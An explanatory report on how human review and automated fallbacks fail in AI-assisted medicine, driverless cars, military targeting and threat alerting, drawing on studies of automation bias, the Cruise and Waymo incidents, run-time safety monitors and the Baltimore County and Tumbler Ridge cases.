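The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

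| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The 70% in the example above is therefore realistic, although these errors were ratings in an experiment, not missed cancers in a clinic.

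Morey, Rayo and Woods tested a task much like the one on the hypothetical ward, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each person rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10, with either no AI help, a predicted risk of an emergency, notes pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages describe concern ratings, so a hospital can't convert them into a miss rate. The notes hardly helped, even when they didn't support the prediction. Experienced nurses might resist a bad prediction better than these participants, most of whom were undergraduates.

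Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided which of three treatments each patient needed. They judged three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the screen hid the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the decisions where the model was wrong or deferred, or would have been:

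| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The clinicians' 31% miss rate without AI already reflects how hard these cases were, so the rise to 41% is a fairly direct measure of automation bias.

The last row matters for any system that passes uncertain cases to a person. Hiding the wrong predictions got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The miss rate was 2 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had used such tools before, and 13 points higher among those who hadn't. The study was too small to test that difference, but the difference is a reason to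 train desk nurses on deferred cases before they handle real ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system as its output gets harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

### When the human check helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

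The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
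| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

In the bird task, people got most of the possible benefit. In the review task, they were barely better than guessing, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that they were also poor at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because in over 95% of the systems studied, the person decided who was right when the two disagreed.

This is a problem for human oversight because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that already showed the effect. In that trial, 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Later trials have found somewhat larger benefits, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic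 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that training physicians to use AI may help.

A person is most useful as a check on the software when they have evidence it lacks. Someone who looks only at the same numbers adds the least. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, so a hospital still has reason to keep the nurse.

The Swedish breast screening trial showed that people don't always follow the machine. In another randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had received AI assessments from those of physicians who hadn't. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

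### Losing the skill to check

Improving a system can make the person checking it less likely to catch its errors. Suppose software misses 10% of dangers and the person misses 40% of those, so together they miss 4%. If the developer halves the software's miss rate to 5%, but the person relaxes and now misses 80% of the dangers the software misses, together they still miss 4%.

In a study by Dell'Acqua that Harvard summarised, recruiters with a visibly poor AI spent longer on each application and checked its claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay* describes AI that is generally reliable but inconsistent as the most dangerous, because it is right often enough that people stop practising the skills they still need when it is wrong.

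The best-known clinical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and other researchers, which compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for finding polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, and the researchers followed the doctors for only a few months. But the doctors were experienced, and a fall of a fifth is large enough to justify hospitals checking for the same effect in their own staff.

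Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests that companies periodically take the AI away to keep people's skills sharp. On the ward, nurses could score a few patients by hand every week before seeing the software's result. The hospital would also learn how well they score by hand, which it needs to know before relying on them when the software fails.

### The school bus in Austin

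On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus picking up children, then drove past it after a remote agent gave a wrong answer, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past with the stop arms still out, the car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

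Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall concerned the car's own decision to move. According to the company's report to NHTSA, the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the fault appeared with a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The report doesn't mention remote assistance, but a car that correctly stays stopped can still drive off if a remote assistant gives it bad advice.

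More incidents followed, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The review that NHTSA opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools had documented 19 violations in Austin, one while a student was crossing, and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. Koopman writes that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating during school bus hours.

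The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that the signals were off, that the vehicle was something else, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?" would be clearer, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. It would be safer still to let the car go only after the agent confirms that the stop arms have folded in.

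In its account, the NTSB doesn't say what the agent could see. The agent may have thought the bus's signals were off because four cars drove past it. An agent who relies on the car's cameras can't see what they miss, so glare that hides a stop arm from the software may hide it from the agent too.

A car's ability to reject a remote agent's advice is least useful when the car requested it because its software was uncertain, since the software then has little basis for disagreeing. But a company can limit how much one answer counts. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a school bus's stop signals are on, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to about 7%. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the threshold formula allows the car to pass only when the chance is below 0.1%. Even a second "No" from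 another agent, with independent errors, would leave a 0.4% chance, so the car should wait until the stop arms fold in or the bus leaves.

### Fast approval in military targeting

Armies face a harder version of this problem when officers approve targets that software has suggested. In April 2024, the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They reportedly knew that the system marked people wrongly about 10% of the time. The Israeli military replied that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must verify targets independently.

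Suppliers may not be able to see how customers use their products. Microsoft, which sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that these had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The statement covered only Microsoft's products, not Lavender.

If the press account is right, the check could have caught very few errors, because a man the system marked wrongly would still pass it. None of these statements includes the most useful figure, the number of wrong targets the officers rejected.

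### How to test the check

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They propose measures including the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch, the time reviewers spend on each case, and how often they override or escalate.

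Airport security already inserts errors of this kind. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real. A hospital could mix altered copies of old charts into the desk nurse's queue, as long as the software intercepts the nurse's decision before anyone acts on it.

The inserted errors should be rare. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency care, simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time and told participants only that it could make mistakes. This works well for comparing screen designs, but people who see an error in one case out of four have good reason to stay alert. If the hospital altered one chart in 100, a desk that reviews 726 charts a day would get about seven test cases a day, or about 200 in four weeks.

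The results could look like these invented ones:

| Inserted error | Test cases | Caught | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low for a deteriorating patient | 50 | 20 (40%) | 25 seconds |
| Score too high for a stable patient | 50 | 44 (88%) | 70 seconds |
| Out-of-date laboratory result | 50 | 15 (30%) | 25 seconds |
| Another patient's readings | 50 | 41 (82%) | 60 seconds |

Nurses catch most false alarms but miss most of the patients who need help, a difference hidden by the overall detection rate of 60%. Judging by the review times, they apparently miss these patients because a low score leads them to skip the chart, which nobody can read properly in 25 seconds. A longer review isn't necessarily careful, though. The results are rough because there were only 50 cases of each type, and the true rate for the first row could be anywhere from 28% to 54%.

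The hospital can use the first row to decide whether the desk is worth having. In the earlier plan, the nurse reviewed 726 assessments, 40 of which preceded a deterioration. If the nurse misses 20% of those 40, the desk prevents harm equal to 389 false alarms, compared with using setting A without reviews. At the 60% miss rate in this test, it prevents harm equal to 85 false alarms, and at about 71% the benefit disappears.

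Kasneci and Kasneci note that a low override rate may mean the system is good or that the review is a formality. Knowing the system's error rate helps distinguish the two. If a hospital's software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the nurse reviewing them overrides it in 10, the nurse has caught at most 20% of its errors. The hospital should also count how often nurses override correct results, because making them distrust everything could raise the share of errors they catch.

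Organizations need to test whether staff catch the system's errors rather than rely on staff opinions, because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

The most informative test compares the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on similar cases, including some where the machine is badly wrong. Few hospitals have published such a comparison for nurses. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 13 reports on AI systems that carry out tasks, found only two that evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

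If the nurse and the system together do worse than the system alone, telling nurses to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The hospital can change what the nurse sees, for example by hiding the score until the nurse has recorded a first opinion, and then insert the same kinds of error again. If the detection rate for deteriorating patients still doesn't rise, the hospital should stop counting the nurse as a safeguard against those misses and either lower the alarm threshold or send someone to the bedside.

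## Choosing what the system does when it or its backup fails

If the nurse or remote agent misses an error or doesn't answer, the fallback determines what happens next. Engineers have to choose it in advance, because a failing system may have lost the sensors or software it would need to choose well.

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something breaks. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. An airliner has no harmless state in mid-air, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, usually by switching to spare computers and power supplies. A driverless car needs to be both fail-safe and fail-operational, because stopping from 130 km/h with moderate braking of 4 m/s² takes nine seconds, and during that time the car still needs steering, brakes and some view of the road.

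### The options

| Option | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody | The system is a ventilator, or a car on a railway crossing |
| Hold the last state | The gap is short and little changes | People mistake the old state for the current one |
| Continue with reduced ability | The working parts can do the easier task | The fault also hides how much the system has lost |
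| Hand over to a person | Someone is alert and has enough time | The person has to work out the situation from nothing |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can still prevent harm | The switch comes too late |

Whether a system can safely hold its last state depends mainly on how long it has to hold it. A car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so it can hold its steering through one missing camera image, but not for two seconds, in which it covers 56 metres. The ward software never reuses old laboratory results and instead marks patients as unscored.

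Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, combined several options in five "degraded states", ordered by severity. The engineering consultants Exponent describe them in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's regulator. After a minor fault, the car kept working until the end of its shift. After a fault in a safety system, it finished its trip under stricter limits and returned to base. After a more serious malfunction, it pulled over at the roadside. If the car lost part of its main driving system, a backup slowed it gradually and steered it clear of intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

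The more capability the car had lost, the worse its stopping place would be, which is a reason to act on small faults early, while the car can still reach a good one.

### How a run-time monitor works

Engineers can't verify a large neural network as thoroughly as they can verify a simple braking program. One solution, the Simplex architecture, uses both. The network normally controls the system, the simple program is the backup, and a run-time monitor switches control between them. The backup can be less capable than the network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to be a simple, verified way of keeping the system safe or making it safe again.

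The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the F-16's ground collision system saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio three times before the system recovered the aircraft.

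A monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It can be too late to switch even before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't avoid it.

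Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped truck. Its backup system can only brake in a straight line, at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

distance the backup needs = 15 × 0.2 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 m

The monitor runs ten times a second:

1. The main software proposes its next command, which triggers a check. The monitor predicts where the car would be a tenth of a second later.
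2. If the truck would still be at least 25.5 metres away, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor switches to the backup. At a steady speed, this happens once the truck is less than 27 metres away, because the car covers 1.5 metres between checks.
3. The backup brakes, and the car ignores further commands from the main software.
4. The main software regains control only when the car meets a release condition, such as having stopped with at least 40 metres of clear road ahead.

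*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor like this for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The researchers gave the robot several backups and calculated in advance where each one could recover on bends of different sharpness. While the robot drives, the monitor checks whether any backup could recover from the predicted position. If none could, it rejects the command and switches to the last backup that passed. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The monitor kept the robot within its limits when the researchers injected faults and when a learned controller was driving. This is good evidence for a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Recovery is harder to guarantee for a car because it also depends on what other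 drivers do.

The condition for returning control to the main software needs a margin. If the main software regained control as soon as the robot was barely recoverable, the two controllers could keep switching back and forth. Jäger and colleagues' backup therefore keeps control until the robot is well inside a smaller region around its path. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently. An automatic return makes sense after a brief disturbance, such as a bump in the pavement, but a person should decide whether to return control after a possible crash.

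### The monitor's own errors

The 25.5-metre figure assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the backup needs 40.5 metres. Switching to the backup at 25.5 metres would then count as a miss by the monitor, because the car would hit the truck at about 34 km/h.

If engineers assumed the road was always wet, the monitor would switch at 42 metres. But on a dry road, the main software might have planned to start braking at 35 metres, which requires a deceleration of only 3.2 m/s², so switching earlier would be a false alarm. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the calculations that fit the bends ahead. A car could similarly use the longer distance only on wet roads, but then failing to detect rain would cause a miss.

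The acceptable false alarm rate for a monitor depends on how safe the fallback is. Suppose a car's main software makes one error every 10,000 hours that would cause a serious crash. The monitor catches 99% of these errors but also stops the car needlessly once every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, it prevents 0.99 crashes on average and makes 100 needless stops. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash, the stops add 0.1 crashes, and the monitor still prevents far more crashes than it causes. If one in 100 does, as might happen on a fast road, the stops add one crash, which cancels the benefit.

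Needless braking is a real problem. *Software may cause unexpected braking*, an August 2024 recall notice, covers 1,194 Cruise driving systems that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist came up from behind. The investigation that led to the recall examined 7,632 hard-braking events, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A fallback also can't help with errors that nothing detects. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) consider a robot that fails at 5% of its tasks and fails to recover from 5% of those failures, so 0.25% of tasks end badly. If the robot detected only half of its failures, 2.6% of tasks would end badly.

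The monitor or the backup can fail too, and a fault in a shared camera or power supply could disable both along with the main software. If the monitor stops responding, the car should switch to the backup. If the backup doesn't respond either, the car should rely on a mechanism that depends on as few parts as possible, such as brakes that a spring applies when the power fails. These brakes should be the last resort because they can't choose a good place to stop.

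### Does less motion mean less risk?

For a driverless car, the usual last step is the minimal risk condition. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, explain that it rests on the assumption that a car that moves less is less likely to cause an accident. This is reasonable when a sensor fails on a quiet street, but it also depends on everyone else being able to get around a stationary car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the name overstates the requirement. The standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the lowest possible.

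Tandon and colleagues list 11 publicly reported incidents from 2022 to 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In another, cars that had pulled over in bad weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. The list shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often stops cause trouble or how many crashes they prevent. Incidents that annoy the public are also more likely to reach the news than uneventful stops.

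Some of the incidents also involve the opposite error, in which a car moves when it should be stationary. One car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, Exponent's reconstruction shows that the car did further harm by moving again after it had stopped, although Tandon and colleagues attribute the extra harm to a sudden stop.

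### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi's. A Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the driver fled. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

The times below come from Exponent's report and from Koopman's analysis of it:

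| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A check on its wheels detects a fault and makes it stop |
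| 8.8 | It comes to rest with the pedestrian still underneath |

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. The robotaxi could have avoided her only by braking the moment she landed. Koopman is more critical, noting that the robotaxi sped up while she was crossing its lane and didn't treat the collision beside it as a warning.

The fallback caused harm after the car had first stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software based its response to a collision on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software had lost accurate track of the pedestrian just before the impact, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it. The software misclassified the frontal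 collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map marked that lane's edge incorrectly, so the software looked for a place to stop further on.

The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nobody had time to intervene. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues the car should have needed their permission to move, since its recent data showed it had probably hit a person and then lost track of her.

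The car stopped because a simple measurement showed that one rear wheel had turned a different distance from the others. The complex software had not identified the person underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The wheel check took four seconds to detect the problem, but without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driving systems and said that with the update, the car would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The 100-million-mile figure looks optimistic, because the crash happened after only about five million miles, and at that rate there was about a 5% chance of one so early. Over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, a fault with Cruise's estimated rate would cause between 3 and 27 such collisions.

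Cruise paid for Exponent's investigation and removed confidential parts before publishing it, though the main findings are unfavourable to the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, relies on Cruise's description of the defect and the remedy. By then Cruise had stopped operating, so there is little evidence of how well the update worked on the road.

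### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in downtown Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo driverless car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, according to officials quoted by The Austin Chronicle.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the car had been picking up a passenger and was sideways across the road, partway through a U-turn. Following Waymo's instructions for responders, a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach the company. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes, but the ambulance had already taken another route.

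Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos at an intersection on the ambulance route they had set up, and ambulances were queuing behind the cars. Officers tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance.

City officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it didn't significantly hinder the response. Nobody has shown that the first car was carrying out a programmed fallback rather than hesitating halfway through a turn. Either way, it blocked the ambulance crew and couldn't clear the road by itself.

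The city had expected Waymo to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but officials said the exclusion zone came late and was much smaller. A car at 25 mph covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, so even if the zone is set up promptly, cars already inside it need a way to drive out.

### A fallback table for a driverless car

The cases suggest different defaults for different failures. This table is for a hypothetical driverless taxi on city streets:

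| Situation | Default | Whom it protects | Whom it endangers | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection to remote staff | Finish the trip, then park and take no new passengers | Passengers, and drivers behind who would meet a sudden stop | People nearby if the car needs advice and can't get it | The car can't proceed without advice, so it parks at the nearest safe place |
| Blocked sensor | Slow down to suit the remaining view, then leave the road | People the car might not detect | Cyclists and drivers who swerve around a slow car | Cleaning restores the sensor, or the remaining view is too poor to move at all |
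| Possible collision | Stop, stay there and ask remote staff to check the cameras | Anyone the car has hit | Passengers and drivers behind | Staff can see all around and under the car, and nobody is there |
| Possible person underneath | Stop and block all movement | The person underneath | Passengers, drivers behind and anyone waiting for an ambulance | A rescuer at the scene has looked and orders the car to move |
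| Emergency vehicle behind | Keep moving until there is room to pull aside | The patient and the crew | Pedestrians and cyclists near the kerb | A person may be underneath, or an officer directs the car elsewhere |

A lost connection is not an immediate danger to a car that can drive by itself. If every car stopped as soon as it lost contact, one network failure would leave cars stuck in traffic all over a city, much as the San Francisco power cut did.

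When a sensor is blocked, the car can calculate a safe speed from how far it can still see. Suppose it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop in time from about 80 km/h if it can see 60 metres ahead, but only from about 43 km/h if it can see 20 metres.

After a possible collision, the threshold formula favours staying put, as it did beside the school bus, because dragging a person is so much worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian can rarely reach the confidence needed to move. The difference between the two harms is smaller on a motorway, where a stationary car puts its passengers in much greater danger. After a light scrape between two cars with nobody on foot nearby, moving to the shoulder is usually safer.

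Two rows can apply at once, so the company also has to rank them. A possible person under the car should come before everything else, including an ambulance behind it, because the ambulance may be able to take another route. The ambulance should come before a blocked side sensor, because the car can still creep out of the way with the sensor blocked. If the car loses its connection after a possible collision, it should stay where it is and must not treat silence as permission to move. A timer that let it pull over after two minutes without an answer could repeat the Cruise crash.

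## Deciding when to alert police, doctors or emergency services

Organisations sometimes detect dangers they can't deal with themselves. A chatbot company can't visit a user who threatens to kill someone, and a school can't safely disarm an attacker, so each has to call the police or another outside service. A false alarm on a hospital ward mostly wastes a nurse's time, but a false report to the police can lead armed officers to confront a teenager, and a missed threat can lead to the death of someone who has never used the system.

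An organisation that may send such alerts has to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, whether a person checks it, who receives the alert, what users have agreed to, and how to withdraw an alert that turns out to be wrong.

### A rare danger among a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, and 100 of them are about to seriously hurt themselves or someone else. The software detects 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

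true alerts = 100 × 90% = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.5% = about 5,000

Only one alert in 57 is correct, because almost all users are harmless. For half the alerts to be correct, the software would have to flag no more than one in 11,000 harmless users, instead of one in 200.

Suppose trained staff read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. They forward 80% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

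| | Dangerous cases reported | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After a human check | 72 | 100 | 42% |

The check prevents 4,900 false reports but misses 18 real cases, which is about 272 false reports prevented for each real case missed. Sending every alert straight to the police would be better only if failing to report one real danger were worse than 272 wrongful reports. The check also takes about 850 hours, at ten minutes per conversation. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, a service of that size would produce 4.5 million false alerts.

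### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, had a human check of this kind. It worked, and armed police came anyway.

The schools use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in the pictures from over 7,000 cameras. Even if each camera raised a false alarm only once in three years, staff would have about six a day to review. Safety staff in the school district's central office are supposed to look at each alert and notify the police only if they confirm it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline for an alert at Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025:

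| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Taki Allen, who was 16, was sitting outside with his football teammates. He told WMAR, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that about eight police cars arrived and the officers got out with guns pointed. They handcuffed and searched him and found a bag of crisps. Omnilert's spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun, but Allen told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of crisps to him. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general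 for education later found that his hand movement, rather than the bag, had triggered the alert, and found no sign of bias in the software.

The principal didn't know that the reviewers had cleared the alert 11 minutes earlier, although the school district says administrators receive cancellations as well as alerts. Sending the cancellation evidently wasn't enough, and nobody had made sure she had seen it. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, but the officers who drove to the school were still responding to a reported weapon.

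### Making a withdrawal reach everyone

Anyone who has received an alert can act on it or pass it on, so a withdrawal has to reach every recipient. If an alert goes to ten people and each has a 5% chance of missing the withdrawal, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them still believes the alert.

The system should therefore record who received each alert, send the withdrawal by the same route, and ask every recipient to acknowledge it, so that staff can phone those who don't. Anyone who passed the alert on has to pass on the withdrawal too. A police dispatcher should be able to check an alert's current status before officers arrive, and at Kenwood there were six minutes to do so.

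Sending fewer alerts would be simpler. If the software had waited for the review, which took about two minutes, before notifying the principal, she would have had nothing to report. But two minutes is a long time in a school shooting, so a school could immediately send an alert marked as unconfirmed to the people who can lock the doors, and let the reviewers decide whether to call the police. If no reviewer answered within, say, a minute, the software could send the alert to the police marked as unreviewed.

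The school district responded mainly with training. It said it would remind staff each year that these notifications are only for awareness, and tell administrators to take concerns to the head of school safety. That may help, but it depends on a principal remembering the procedure while believing that someone at the school has a gun.

A few weeks later, police searched another school in the county after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Making the software less sensitive isn't an obvious solution, though. ArcaMax noted that an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun used in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school.

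### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered both whether to ban it and whether to report it. They banned it but, according to the letter, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

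She had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen of the company's employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided against it.

Lawsuits filed by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "completely untrue" that public relations played a part.

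Few outsiders can judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

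OpenAI has since loosened its standard. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

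The "imminent" standard is still a problem because it will tend to miss people who become dangerous slowly, unless someone reviews their cases again. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was about to happen.

Lowering a threshold also doesn't reopen cases already decided under the old one. The letter says that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with experts "several months ago", which may have been before the shooting. If so, checking recent bans against the new criteria could have led to a report in time. A company that lowers its threshold should review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

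### How low should the threshold be?

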